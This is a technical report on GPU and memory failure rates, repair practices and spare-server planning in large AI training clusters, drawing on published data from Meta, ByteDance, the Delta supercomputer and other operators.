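# Hardware failure rates and human maintenance of large computing clusters

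## What is inside an AI training cluster and how reliability is measured

An AI training cluster is a large set of computers wired together to train an AI model. Nearly all the arithmetic runs on GPUs (graphics processing units), chips that do many simple operations at once. The biggest clusters have more than 100,000 GPUs. At that size, some hardware breaks every day, and technicians replace it by hand.

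"Unattended running time" here means how long a facility delivers a stated share of its computing capacity with no human or robot touching the hardware. The share has to be stated because a facility might drop below 99 percent within weeks and still deliver half its capacity years later.

"Failure" can mean either an interruption or a permanent fault. An interruption is any event that stops a running job, whether or not a part is broken. A permanent fault is one that no restart, reset or reconfiguration clears, so somebody has to replace the part or stop using it. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024), a study of two clusters at Meta, makes the same distinction. It classes a network link that drops out and comes back as a transient error, while degraded hardware has to go to the vendor for repair or replacement.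 The best-known published figures count interruptions, but an unattended facility gradually loses capacity to permanent faults.

### From the chip to the building

A GPU package holds the processor and, beside it, stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Technicians can't replace a single memory stack in the data center, so a permanent memory fault means replacing the whole GPU.

GPUs sit in servers. In the GB300 NVL72, a rack that NVIDIA began shipping in 2025, each server is a flat tray with four GPUs and two ordinary processors (CPUs). NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components* lists 1,152 gigabytes of HBM per tray, along with solid-state drives and network adapters. When one part fails, the parts around it usually become unavailable too. Kokolis and colleagues describe how, in Meta's research clusters, a serious hardware alarm makes the scheduling software withdraw the entire server. Each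 server there holds eight GPUs, so one failed GPU makes seven working ones unavailable. A fault domain is the set of equipment that stops working when one part in it fails.

Eighteen trays make a rack of 72 GPUs. The GPUs are connected by NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range link between GPUs, through nine switch trays with two switch chips each. Every GPU has one link to each of those 18 chips, so a dead switch chip cuts the NVLink bandwidth of all 72 GPUs by an eighteenth. *A developer's guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale*, by Google's Prabhudev and Ketkar, explains that with rack-sized systems, operators have to manage whole groups of connected trays, where they used to manage single machines. The 2026 successor, the Vera Rubin NVL72, has 1.3 million components and 5,000 copper cables. NVIDIA says that this rack will keep running with several switch trays missing, and that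 staff can replace a switch tray without stopping the rest.

Traffic between racks instead goes through network adapters, one per GPU. For longer distances, an optical transceiver, a small module at the end of the cable, turns the electrical signal into light and sends it down a fiber to a switch. A failed adapter or transceiver cuts one GPU off from the other racks, and a failed switch at the bottom of the network cuts off every GPU plugged into it. Higher up, designers normally provide parallel paths, so losing a switch there slows traffic but doesn't disconnect any GPUs. A link can also slow down without failing completely, which is harder to detect. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on software for communication between GPUs, describes "gray failures", in which a component keeps working at reduced speed for thousands of training steps.

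A GB300 rack needs up to 142 kilowatts, and practically all of that power becomes heat. In the slightly older GB200 rack, coolant flows through metal plates attached to the CPUs and GPUs while fans cool everything else, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware*. A coolant distribution unit pumps the coolant around a closed loop and transfers its heat to a second loop of facility water. One unit can serve up to eight racks, or 576 GPUs, according to the server maker Supermicro's *SuperCluster GB300 NVL72* (2026) datasheet. The unit has one more pump than it needs, so a single pump failure doesn't stop the cooling.

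Losing all the pumps can shut a data center down in less than a minute, according to tests in which Alkharabsheh, Ramakrishnan and Sammakia cut off the liquid cooling of servers. Those servers were older and ran cooler than today's. Vertiv's *Why your liquid cooling investment needs dedicated power protection* puts the time for a high-power chip to reach its thermal limit at under a second, though Vertiv sells that protection. Designers add spare coolant volume or a small storage tank to slow the temperature rise, as a column from the engineering society ASME explains. This helps when the central cooling plant lags behind, but it does little for a chip whose coolant has stopped moving.

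Power shelves in the rack convert incoming alternating current to direct current at about 50 volts and feed it to a shared metal bar. The GB200 rack has eight 33-kilowatt shelves, 264 kilowatts in all, for a load of about 120 kilowatts, so it could keep running if half the shelves failed. A failure of the shared bar would stop all 72 GPUs. Further upstream, backup batteries carry the load when grid power drops, until generators start. A dead battery has no effect until the next time grid power drops, when everything that depends on it stops. According to Vertiv, most liquid cooling systems have no backup power of their own, in which case the chips would soon shut themselves off even with working batteries.

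### Failure rates and how they add up

The failure rate is the expected number of failures per unit per year, counting only the units still working. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, compares it to a speedometer reading because it can change from one instant to the next.

Hard drives are a clear example of the annual failure rate because the storage company Backblaze publishes its records. In 2025 its drives ran for 115,638,676 drive-days, or about 316,800 drive-years, and 4,317 drives failed, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cloud storage company releases its 2025 hard drive reliability report*. Dividing the failures by the drive-years gives an annual failure rate of 1.36 percent.

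Mean time between failures (MTBF) is the average operating time between failures. When the failure rate is constant, MTBF is one divided by that rate, or about 73 years for these drives. This means that a group of 73 drives would have about one failure a year at their current failure rate. It does not predict how long a single drive will last, because it does not account for aging.

The bathtub curve plots failure rate against age. The rate starts high because some units leave the factory with defects, and it falls over several weeks to a few months as those units fail. It then stays flat for a long period before rising as materials wear out. Real failure rates follow this curve only loosely. In Backblaze's *Are Hard Drives Getting Better?*, the 2013 data peaked at 13.73 percent a year for drives aged three years and three months. The 2021 data peaked at 14.24 percent at seven years and nine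 months, and the 2025 data at only 4.25 percent, at ten years and three months. The rate for first-year drives in 2025 was just over 1.3 percent, so the early peak had nearly disappeared. Some of the improvement may be an artifact, since Backblaze now retires many working drives before they can fail.

For AI hardware, there is little data on the right-hand side of the curve, which shows failures late in life. NVIDIA shipped its first 72-GPU racks in 2024, so none has run long enough to show how failure rates change as the racks age. More is known about early failures, on the left-hand side. *SIGMA* (2025), a paper about training on newly introduced AI chips, describes frequent disruptions on that hardware.

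On the flat stretch the mathematics is easy. If a part has a constant failure rate $r$, the probability that it is still working after time $t$ is

$$S(t) = \exp(-rt).$$

At an illustrative failure rate of 5 percent a year, about 95 percent of the parts survive one year, 78 percent survive five and 61 percent survive ten. After a time equal to the MTBF, 37 percent are left.

This formula describes parts that nobody replaces. NIST distinguishes such a population, which shrinks until every unit has failed, from a repairable system, in which someone repairs each failure and the number of working units stays up. A staffed data center is a repairable system. If technicians stopped coming, it would become a shrinking population, and the exponential curve would apply to the whole building, at least while the failure rate stayed constant.

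The second formula concerns a system that needs all of its parts. If $N$ parts fail independently, each at rate $r$, the chance that every one of them survives to time $t$ is $\exp(-rt)$ multiplied by itself $N$ times, or $\exp(-Nrt)$. The system therefore fails at rate $Nr$, and its MTBF is

$$\frac{1}{Nr}.$$

If a part has an MTBF of 50,000 hours, or nearly six years, a job that needs 16,384 of them stops about every three hours (50,000 / 16,384 = 3.05). This example comes from *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI took the 50,000 hours from Meta's record of training its Llama 3 model. The figure measures the average time between interruptions, not the time until a GPU dies.

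Measurements match the formula reasonably well. In the Meta clusters that Kokolis and colleagues studied, jobs on 8 GPUs ran for an average of 47.7 days between failures. The formula therefore predicts 8.9 hours for jobs on 1,024 GPUs, which is 128 times as many, and the observed average was 7.9 hours. For 16,384 GPUs, they project 1.8 hours, somewhat worse than Epoch AI's figure of three hours. Their projection is for an older type of GPU and a different mix of work.

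The assumption of a constant failure rate holds up less well. Over about a year, the rate in the larger of the two clusters varied between roughly 2.5 and 17.5 failures per 1,000 server-days. A driver bug caused one wave of failures, and bad network links on a handful of servers caused another. Some of the increase came from better detection, because each new automatic health check exposed previously undetected faults. None of these causes was related to the age of the chips. Any single value of $r$ for a cluster is therefore an average over months with quite different failure rates.

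### Why training stops and inference mostly carries on

A training job needs every part to work. In each step, every GPU processes its share of the data, and then all of them exchange the resulting corrections to the model before the next step begins. At Meta, a step takes about 20 seconds. If one GPU doesn't deliver its corrections, the rest have to wait, and standard software stops and restarts the whole job.

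What saves the job from starting over at the beginning is the checkpoint, a saved copy of its state. After a failure the operators (or, more often now, their software) replace the faulty server with a healthy one, load the last checkpoint and redo the work since then. Saving takes time, so there is a best interval. Let $c$ be the time one save costs and $t$ the time between saves. A failure strikes on average halfway between two saves, so the fraction of time lost is

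$$L(t) = \frac{c}{t} + \frac{Nrt}{2},$$

which is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2c/(Nr)}$. With Epoch AI's figures for the Llama 3 run, 2.5 seconds per save and a stop every three hours, the best interval is about four minutes and the loss about 2.1 percent. Saving once an hour, which Kokolis and colleagues found typical for larger jobs on their clusters, would cost the same run around 16 percent.

The formula leaves out restart time, which dominates at the largest scale. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta lost only 3 to 5 percent of its time on about 32,000 GPUs. At 100,000 GPUs, the paper reports a failure every 18 minutes and up to 10 minutes to recover from each, which leaves as little as 8 minutes of work in every 18, or 44 percent. Larger jobs fail more often and also take longer to restart. Reconnecting the GPUs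 takes about 200 seconds at 98,000 GPUs, compared with 17 seconds at 16,000. The paper's remedy is to split the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each training its own copy of the model on different data, so that when a GPU fails, only its group restarts. This raised the share of time spent on useful work to 80 percent.

Epoch AI concludes that failures will not limit the size of training runs, which looks right for staffed clusters. But this conclusion depends on a supply of spare servers. For a cluster of a million GPUs in 125,000 servers, Epoch AI assumes that 20 servers fail each hour and that each takes a day to replace, so the cluster needs 480 idle servers in reserve. If nobody refilled that reserve, it would be empty after a day. In practice it would last longer, because many of those failures are interruptions that a reboot fixes. How much longer depends on what fraction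 are permanent faults. Checkpoints would not make the reserve last longer, because they only save the training run's progress.

Inference, the use of a finished model to answer requests, is much less fragile than training. An operator runs many separate copies of the model, and each copy needs only the GPUs it occupies. Even if each copy fills a whole 72-GPU rack, 16,384 GPUs hold 227 copies. A GPU failure that would stop an entire training job then removes one copy, or 0.4 percent of capacity, and other copies take over its requests. Goodput, the useful computation completed per unit of time, falls roughly in proportion to the amount of broken hardware, which engineers call graceful degradation. This holds only to the extent that the copies fail independently. If eight racks share a coolant distribution unit and all its pumps stop, all eight copies fail together.

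## Interrupted jobs, failed parts and repair visits

Operators of AI clusters publish how often their training jobs stop, but counts of replaced parts are much harder to find. The two numbers can differ widely, partly because one faulty server can stop the same job several times before anyone identifies the server. Estimating how long a cluster could run unattended requires knowing how many of the published interruptions ended with a technician opening a server.

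### The recovery ladder

When a job fails, operators try the easiest remedy first and go on to the next only if the fault persists. The usual order is to retry the job, restart the process, reset the GPU, reboot the server, move the job to a spare server, reseat a part, and then replace it. Software can do all of these except reseating and replacing parts, which someone must do by hand.

A retry is enough when the fault goes away by itself, as a flickering network link often does. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes ByteRobust, which manages training jobs at the Chinese internet company ByteDance. For network problems, ByteRobust typically waits for a second alert within five minutes before it takes a server out of the job. Across 19 jobs on 9,600 GPUs or more, restarting fixed 22.7 percent of failures. *From Detection to Recovery*,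 by the software company Lablup (2026), describes a cluster of 504 GPUs where software relaunched failed jobs about every 11 minutes. Of 12 such series of attempts, four got training going again, three of them on the first retry, while another failed 30 times in a row.

NVIDIA's driver records errors on the GPU itself in the server's log, using a numbered code called an Xid. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Xid Errors with the Xid Catalog* explains how to look up the recommended action for each code. On Lablup's cluster, a page fault in GPU memory required only restarting the process. NVLink errors required a GPU reset, which clears the chip's state while the server keeps running, though every program using that GPU has to stop first. Code 79 means that the GPU "has fallen off the bus", so the server can no longer detect it, and Lablup's table lists a reboot as the required action.

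Recommendations for code 79 differ, however. NVIDIA's *GPU Node Triage* tells operators to take all work off the server and report the problem to the server's vendor. Lablup's own recommendations, later in its report, list code 79 among the errors for which software should stop retrying and call an operator. Operators evidently can't tell from the code alone whether a reboot will be enough.

Reboots do clear some faults completely. In Meta's later training run on about 32,000 GPUs, Salpekar and colleagues attribute 39 of 678 interruptions to faults in the kernel, the core of the operating system. These faults were typically transient, and rebooting the server cleared them.

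If the server still misbehaves, the scheduling software cordons it, meaning it sends no new work there, and restarts the job elsewhere from its last checkpoint. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a paper about training an open language model, describes a simple version. Before each job, the scheduler makes the assigned GPUs multiply two arrays of numbers. If a server fails this test, the scheduler cordons it, flags it for repair and sends the job to another server.

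*HardwareDx* (Wen, Markowitz and colleagues, 2026) describes how technicians at Google repair such a server with the help of diagnostic software. Software first runs stress tests on the machine for many hours. If it fails them, a diagnostic system picks out the part most likely to be faulty from more than 100 replaceable parts and tells a technician what to do. If that part is the CPU, the technician first reseats it (takes it out and plugs it back in). If the machine fails the tests again, the technician replaces the CPU, and if that doesn't help, the motherboard. After a certain number of rounds, expert technicians diagnose the machine manually.

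HardwareDx is an AI model that diagnoses hardware faults. In a live trial against Google's hand-written rules, it shortened the average repair by 18.3 percent on servers with NVIDIA's H100 GPUs and by 16.1 percent on servers with TPUs, Google's own AI chips. The automatic system could diagnose 93.9 percent of the H100 cases, up from 83.1 percent. A technician still has to reseat or swap the part.

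Some repairs cannot be done on site. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering AI inference after hardware failures, reports that 2 to 5 percent of hardware at IBM failed each month and that many of the failures needed repair by the vendor.

Faults that can be fixed by reseating a loose connector are hard to classify. No part is dead and the technician needs no replacement, but software can't push the connector back in. Wen and colleagues write that many failures may need only a single reseat. In a building with nobody inside, whatever depends on the loose connector stays unusable, so for unattended running the fault belongs with the permanent ones.

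### What Meta counted while training Llama 3

The most widely cited record of failures in a large training run is Meta's, from the training of Llama 3 405B, a language model that it released in 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times. Meta had planned 47 of these stops, for example to upgrade firmware or change the training data. It sorted the other 419 by cause:

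| Cause | Interruptions |
|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 |
| GPU high-bandwidth memory (HBM) | 72 |
| Software bug | 54 |
| Network switch or cable | 35 |
| Unplanned host maintenance | 32 |
| Memory on the GPU chip itself (SRAM) | 19 |
| GPU system processor | 17 |
| Network adapter | 7 |
| Communication timeout, cause unknown | 7 |
| Silent data corruption (wrong results with no error message) | 6 |
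| GPU thermal interface or sensor | 6 |
| Solid-state drive | 3 |
| Power supply | 3 |
| Server chassis, expansion board, CPU, system memory, software dependency (2 each) | 10 |

The published table contains an inconsistency. It attributes 148 of the 419 cases to faulty GPUs, which is 35.3 percent, but gives their share as 30.1 percent. That share would fit a count of 126, as would the paper's statement that GPU problems of all kinds made up 58.7 percent of the total. However, the counts add up to 419 only if the count for faulty GPUs is 148. The calculations below use the counts.

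Despite all these stops, the job spent more than 90 percent of the time on useful training. It needed significant manual intervention only three times in the 54 days, and automation handled the other stops. That count covers only the work of getting the job running again, not the repairs technicians made to servers after the job had resumed. If even half of the 220 events that Meta blamed on faulty GPUs or their HBM required a new GPU, technicians had to replace about two GPUs a day.

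Two quite different failure rates follow from the same record. Dividing the total running time by all 419 interruptions gives

$$\frac{16{,}384 \times 54 \times 24 \text{ hours}}{419} \approx 50{,}700 \text{ GPU-hours per interruption.}$$

Epoch AI's figure of 50,000 hours comes from these 419 interruptions. It is much too low as an estimate of how long a GPU lasts, because software bugs caused 54 of the interruptions, network problems caused 35 and host maintenance caused 32.

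For the GPUs themselves, the better starting point is the 220 events blamed on faulty GPUs or HBM. Running 16,384 GPUs for 54 days amounts to about 2,424 GPU-years, so the rate is

$$\frac{148 + 72}{2{,}424} \approx 0.09 \text{ per GPU-year,}$$

or one event for every 11 years of GPU operation. If the true count of faulty GPUs was 126, the rate is 0.08.

This is an upper bound on the rate of permanent faults of these two kinds, because some of the 220 events probably cleared after a reset or reboot, and one bad GPU may account for several of them. The rate of all GPU faults could be higher. Meta attributed another 48 interruptions to other GPU problems, and including them all would raise the figure to 0.11. The figure also excludes faults that never interrupted the job, such as those found by a health check while a server was idle. In addition, 54 days is too short to show wear.

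How far the real rate lies below the bound depends partly on how often the same hardware fails repeatedly. On Meta's 32,000-GPU run, Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors to seven servers, about five interruptions each. Finding each faulty server took several hours to several days. Kokolis and colleagues call such machines "lemon nodes", meaning servers that keep making jobs fail although health checks and repair procedures don't identify them. Detecting and removing them cut the failure rate of jobs on 512 or more GPUs from 14 percent to 4 percent. Lablup found that three of its 63 servers accounted for more than half of all exclusions from training jobs, though operators excluded some servers because they suspected slowness, without confirming a defect.

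So there are fewer broken servers than interruptions. Repair visits may not fall in proportion, because a faulty server may pass its tests and soon return to the repair queue. In ByteDance's experience, for example, NVIDIA's diagnostic tool detects only about 70 percent of cases of silent data corruption.

### ByteRobust removes servers first and diagnoses them later

ByteDance's totals are much larger than Meta's and are an even poorer measure of broken parts. In three months, ByteRobust identified 38,236 explicit failures, which come with a clear error message or exit code, and 5,948 implicit ones, in which a job hangs, slows down or produces meaningless numbers. (The rows in the paper's table total slightly more, 39,687 and 6,096.) These figures cover 778,135 jobs across the company's whole training platform.

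Many of these failures did not involve defective hardware, including 6,095 cases of overloaded CPUs, 5,567 of servers running out of ordinary memory and 2,755 of full disks. The largest group was 19,968 errors in CUDA, NVIDIA's software for programming GPUs. Either a bad chip or bad code can cause these errors. Wan and colleagues investigated 62 illegal memory accesses, which can also have either cause, in a month of large jobs and traced 41 to users' code and 21 to infrastructure. The categories that most clearly describe hardware contain 188 GPU memory errors, 76 unavailable GPUs and 47 disk faults. These add up to 311, but the total number of hardware faults must be higher because many of the CUDA errors and hangs must also be hardware faults.

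ByteRobust is designed to remove suspect servers quickly, because thousands of GPUs may stand idle while engineers look for the exact cause of a failure, whereas wrongly removing a few healthy servers does little harm. It checks the GPUs every 10 seconds and the network every 30. If a GPU or a disk has clearly failed, the system immediately stops the job, evicts the server (takes it out of the job and blocks it from returning) and brings in a replacement. These evictions resolved 32.5 percent of failures in the 19 large jobs.

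When no server is obviously at fault, ByteRobust stops the job and runs diagnostic tests. If every server passes, it assumes the fault was temporary and restarts the job. If the job fails again, it undoes recent code changes. The last resort is a kind of group testing, in which the software divides the servers into groups, replays a reduced version of the job on each group, then regroups the servers and repeats the test. With 24 servers, for example, it can form six groups of four, then six new groups that each share at most one server with any old group. The faulty server is the one that was in a failing group both times. Only 1.2 percent of failures reached this stage.

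Hangs need another method, because a hung job produces no error message. ByteRobust compares what the processes on each server were doing when the job froze. Most healthy servers are stuck at the same point in the program, so it looks for any stuck elsewhere and evicts the whole group of servers to which those outliers all belong. On a 9,600-GPU job, this can mean evicting eight servers when only one or two are faulty. In one case it evicted six servers, and the job continued without them. Several days of stress testing then showed that two of the six had defective GPUs.

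The replacements are warm standbys, spare servers that have already passed their checks and loaded the software. ByteDance uses past failure rates to calculate how many servers are likely to fail at the same time, and keeps enough standbys to cover 99 percent of cases. A job on 1,024 servers needs four standbys.

With ByteRobust, ByteDance achieved up to 97 percent effective training time on a three-month job with 9,600 GPUs in 1,200 servers. The job had 175 incidents, including 20 in which engineers wanted to change the code or data. Of these incidents, 143 ended with an eviction, and 15 of those evictions came from the analysis of hangs and slowdowns. If each of these 15 removed eight servers and every other eviction removed one, there were 248 server removals in total. Many of the removed servers were presumably healthy and soon went back into service. But at about 1.6 evictions a day,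 a pool of four standbys would last two or three days if nobody refilled it.

Failures became more frequent towards the end of the run. Wan and colleagues attribute this partly to new code for training on long texts and partly to the length of the run, which they say made the cluster more vulnerable.

### Why goodput can stay high while broken servers pile up

Reports on training systems often give the share of failures that software resolved automatically, but a failure can count as resolved while someone at the company providing the servers still has work to do. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists 99 failures during a large reinforcement-learning run, 89 of which resolved automatically. For a coordinated restart of the job, it defines recovery as complete at the first training step after the restart. It also says that most of the server failures came from power faults, which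 the provider promptly fixed.

*SIGMA* describes a Microsoft cluster of about 2,000 newly introduced AI chips. Between March and July 2025, the share of hardware failures from which jobs recovered automatically rose from 43 percent to 98 percent, and the average time to get a job running again fell from two and a half hours to about ten minutes. When software could not fix a fault, the platform could only open a repair ticket with the team that runs the physical machines. Repairs often took several days, delayed mainly by the schedule for servicing the chips. The paper also reports that the time to bring a failed server back into use fell to about five hours, but this figure assumes that a replacement is available immediately. It includes the time to detect the fault and validate the server, but not the time to repair it.

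A simple formula explains why operators can live with slow repairs. If $f$ servers a day need a technician, and each is out of service for $D$ days on average, then the number out of service at any time settles at

$$Q = fD.$$

In Epoch AI's million-GPU example, $Q$ is the reserve of 480 servers. If repairs took two days instead of one, $Q$ would be 960, still less than 1 percent of the cluster. If the cluster has that many spare servers, the longer repairs hardly affect the training job.

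If repairs stop altogether, $Q$ grows by $f$ servers every day. Suppose a job needs 1,200 servers, the cluster has 1,250, and one server a day develops a fault that only a technician can fix. The job keeps its full size for 50 days. Each failure causes the same short pause as before, and goodput is the same on day 49 as on day 1, although 49 servers are waiting for repair. The first failure after the 50 spare servers run out stops the job, which can't restart unless the operators have designed it to run on fewer servers.

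Lablup's cluster ran into this limit on a small scale. Its main training job needed 60 of the 63 servers, and operators often used the three spares for other work. At one point, technicians had replaced faulty hardware, but the repaired servers couldn't rejoin the cluster because nobody had renewed the GPU software licenses. The job retried automatically for hours, and every attempt failed because fewer than 60 servers were available.

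## How often GPUs and their memory fail

The Llama 3 record puts an upper bound of about 9 percent a year on permanent faults in GPUs and their memory. Counts of the GPUs that a cluster's staff replaced give a closer estimate, but few operators publish them. The clearest count comes from Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and implies a rate far below 9 percent.

### Six replacements on the Delta supercomputer

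Delta has 448 A100s, an NVIDIA data center GPU from 2020, and 608 H100s, from the generation after it. Cui, Patke and colleagues (2025), in *Story of Two GPUs*, analyzed error logs covering 895 days for the A100s and 146 days for the H100s, both ending in March 2025. In that time, staff replaced four A100s that would no longer boot and two H100s with memory faults. Dividing by the operating time gives

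$$\frac{4}{1{,}098 \text{ GPU-years}} \approx 0.4\% \text{ a year}, \qquad \frac{2}{243 \text{ GPU-years}} \approx 0.8\% \text{ a year}$$

for the A100s and the H100s respectively.

Because these counts are so small, the 95 percent confidence intervals are wide, running from 0.1 to 0.9 percent for the A100s and from 0.1 to 3 percent for the H100s. Even the upper limit for the H100s is only a third of the Llama 3 bound.

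Delta's GPUs run under fairly mild conditions, though. Its A100s were busy 51 percent of the time on average and its H100s 41 percent, at mean temperatures of 40°C and 37°C. Each H100 shares a module with a CPU, and Cui and colleagues think this tighter packaging prevents some connection faults. The failure count also starts after a testing phase in which staff replaced defective hardware. A training cluster that runs at full load from its first week would presumably lose more GPUs.

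Replacement counts also depend on the operator's policy. Delta's staff replace a GPU when its built-in memory repair keeps failing. An operator that replaced GPUs after fewer failed repairs would replace more of them for the same faults.

### Thousands of errors for each dead GPU

Over the same period, Delta's logs contained 14,821 critical errors on the A100s and 1,821 on the H100s. That is about 3,700 errors for every A100 replaced and 900 for every H100 replaced.

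The memory management unit, the circuit that translates a program's memory addresses into physical locations, accounted for 60 percent of these errors on the A100s and 95 percent on the H100s. A hardware fault can cause such an error, but so can a program that tries to use an address that doesn't exist. An unknown but possibly large share of the total was therefore not caused by broken hardware.

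The most fragile piece of A100 hardware was the GPU System Processor (GSP), a small processor on the GPU that takes over some of the driver's work from the CPU. It produced 3,857 errors. In over 99 percent of cases, the error either recurred or left the GPU unusable until someone reset it or rebooted the server. Delta's engineers saw these errors mostly during heavy machine-learning benchmarks, but bugs in the GSP's software can also cause them. Amazon's cloud division recommends switching the GSP off. The H100s had only three GSP errors, and Cui and colleagues attribute the low number to better drivers and tighter integration.

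An earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (2025), reports that only 31 jobs ran into a GSP error and that all 31 failed. The count of GSP errors is much higher, at 3,857, probably because the analysis merges identical log messages only if they arrive within five seconds of each other, so one hung processor can add many errors. Of the 1.4 million jobs submitted, 3,359 failed within 20 seconds of a GPU error, which is about 2 percent of all failed jobs.

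Recovery rarely required a new part. On average, staff got a server back into service in 0.88 hours if it held A100s and 2.2 hours if it held H100s. Most of that time went into draining the server (letting its other jobs finish while giving it no new ones) and rebooting it. The time varied a lot. One GSP error took a server out for 23 hours, while another server was back two minutes after a memory error. With an error every 154 hours on each A100 server, availability comes to

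$$\frac{154}{154 + 0.88} \approx 99.4\%,$$

and the same calculation gives 99.3 percent for the H100 servers. The missing 0.6 or 0.7 percent consists almost entirely of work that an engineer or a program can do remotely, so it would not grow much if technicians stopped coming.

Cui and colleagues also simulated a month-long job that needs all 608 H100s at once. To keep the job available 99.9 percent of the time, the cluster would need 5 percent more GPUs, or 31. If recovery took five minutes instead of 2.2 hours, 2 percent would be enough. In the first version of the study, which covered 1,168 GPUs over 855 days, the requirement was 5 to 20 percent. These spares fill in for servers while they reboot. An unattended cluster would need further spares to replace GPUs that never return to service.

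### Why memory looks robust on Delta and fragile at Meta

The first version of the Delta study also reported that GPU memory was over 30 times more reliable than the rest of the GPU's hardware. In Meta's Llama 3 run, by contrast, memory was the second most common cause of interruptions, accounting for 72 of 419.

The Delta ratio was high mainly because the other hardware produced so many errors. In the final data, the A100s had 34 uncorrectable memory errors and 3,857 GSP errors, while the H100s had 24 uncorrectable memory errors and three GSP errors. Excluding the ambiguous memory-management errors, memory was the most reliable component on the A100 and the least reliable on the H100.

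Comparing the memory rates directly removes most of the conflict. Delta's A100s had 0.03 uncorrectable memory errors per GPU-year, and its H100s had 0.10. Meta had 72 memory interruptions in 2,424 GPU-years, which is also 0.03 per GPU-year. Meta's memory therefore failed no more often than Delta's, and possibly less often. The counts are not fully comparable, because Meta recorded only events that stopped its one large job, while Delta's logs include errors on idle GPUs.

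Delta's H100s had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per GPU-year as its A100s. Most of this difference comes from memory capacity, which is 96 gigabytes on each H100 and 40 on each A100. Per gigabyte, the average time between errors was only about a quarter shorter on the H100s. Cui and colleagues suspect that the rest is due to the newer memory's lower signaling voltage and its larger number of stacks, which makes heat harder to remove. They did not test either explanation directly, and the H100 rate is based on only 24 errors from the chips' first months of use.

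The paper also concludes that memory errors are the main reason jobs fail on H100s. Its table of failed jobs links 93 failed H100 jobs to memory-management errors and at most 15 to faults in the memory itself, which supports this conclusion only if users caused most of the memory-management errors.

Identical chips can also have very different error rates at different sites. *Understanding the Landscape of Ampere GPU Memory Errors* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 10,693 A100-generation GPUs in three supercomputers (Delta, Polaris and Perlmutter). GPU memory stores check bits with the data so the chip can correct one wrong bit and detect two. The rate of uncorrectable double-bit errors was about 2,500 times higher on Polaris than on Delta.

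This gap comes largely from bursts of errors. Polaris had no double-bit errors on two thirds of days, but it logged 39,144 of them on October 26, 2023. Delta had two double-bit events in 388 days. The share of GPUs affected was below 0.53 percent on each machine over periods of 259 to 388 days. The number of affected GPUs is much more useful than the number of errors for estimating how many GPUs a cluster will lose, because a single bad GPU can produce tens of thousands of errors.

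Zhu and colleagues found no strong correlation between memory errors and temperature, power draw or how busy the GPUs were. Which GPUs had errors also changed over time, so removing the worst ones in the first year would not have eliminated the errors.

### What other clusters add

Meta's two research clusters provide a much larger sample than Delta, but the data are mostly about interruptions. Kokolis and colleagues cover about 24,000 A100s over 11 months, with 4 million jobs and more than 150 million GPU-hours. Software checks each server every five minutes. A server is removed immediately if it has a serious problem, such as an inaccessible GPU or an uncorrectable memory error.

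Jobs on 1,024 GPUs averaged 7.9 hours between failures, or about 1.1 interruptions per GPU-year. The projection of 1.8 hours for jobs on 16,384 GPUs works out to about 0.3 per GPU-year. Both rates are higher than the 0.17 of the Llama 3 run, partly because a small group of servers failed repeatedly. When Meta removed these "lemon nodes", the failure rate of large jobs fell by enough to suggest that the nodes had caused about 70 percent of those failures.

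The Meta data also show that studies based on NVIDIA's Xid error codes, such as the one on Delta, can miss failures. When a GPU lost its connection to the rest of the server, the matching Xid was missing 57 percent of the time on the larger cluster and 37 percent on the smaller one. Delta's logs show ten A100s and no H100s losing this connection, but the true numbers may be higher.

IBM's often-repeated failure rate of 2 to 5 percent a month is harder to interpret. *ReviveMoE*, a Huawei paper, takes it secondhand from another paper. The rate is for servers, not GPUs, and *ReviveMoE* doesn't specify how long a server had to be down to count as failed or whether it needed a new part. If each server has eight GPUs, the rate equals 0.03 to 0.075 failures per GPU-year, including faults in the server's other parts. That is close to the Llama 3 bound and several times Delta's replacement rate. It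 would be consistent with most failed servers returning to service after a reset or a reseated connector, but it can't confirm this.

Blackwell, the generation after the H100, has a much shorter public record. *From Detection to Recovery* lists 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 B200s, or about 0.22 per GPU-year. This is slightly more than for the H100s in the Llama 3 run, but with so few failures the difference could easily be due to chance. Five of the 17 were NVLink errors, two were memory errors, and in two cases a GPU dropped off the bus. Another five were problems with no error code, such as slow performance.

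The report compares these figures with those from Minder, a ByteDance system that monitored about 1,500 servers. Memory errors made up 38.9 percent of failures on those servers, and NVLink errors made up 1.7 percent. The two clusters used different chips and different monitoring, so the contrast isn't good evidence that Blackwell has better memory or worse links.

Many repair tickets concern something other than broken hardware. Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings*, classified the tickets from a ByteDance cluster of more than 1,000 GPUs and attributed 41 percent to hardware faults, 46 percent to software, and 13 percent to the building or its environment.

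The paper mainly describes Falcon, a system that predicts GPU faults from temperature, power draw and error counts. In tests on four kinds of fault, the median warning came 17 to 36 hours before the ticket. Falcon caught 80 percent of overheating faults, but only 42 percent of failed memory repairs and a third of the cases with too many uncorrectable memory errors. Its warnings were correct 63 percent of the time for overheating, but only 22 percent of the time for unexplained power faults. ByteDance's production version covers failed memory repairs and is tuned to avoid false alarms, with 80 percent of its alerts confirmed within two days. In an unattended cluster, software could use such warnings to move work off a GPU before it fails, though the GPU would usually still be lost.

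The cloud company Modal uses far more GPUs, but it rents them from four cloud providers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle). *Keeping 20,000 GPUs healthy* (Belotti and Chang, 2025) describes large differences between these providers, without saying which had which problem. For several months, one provider's H100s ran so hot that some reached 94°C and slowed to about half their peak performance. At another, the A10s (a smaller GPU) in one region had unusually frequent uncorrectable memory errors. These observations seem at odds with the weak correlations that Zhu and colleagues found, although overheating can slow a GPU without corrupting its memory.

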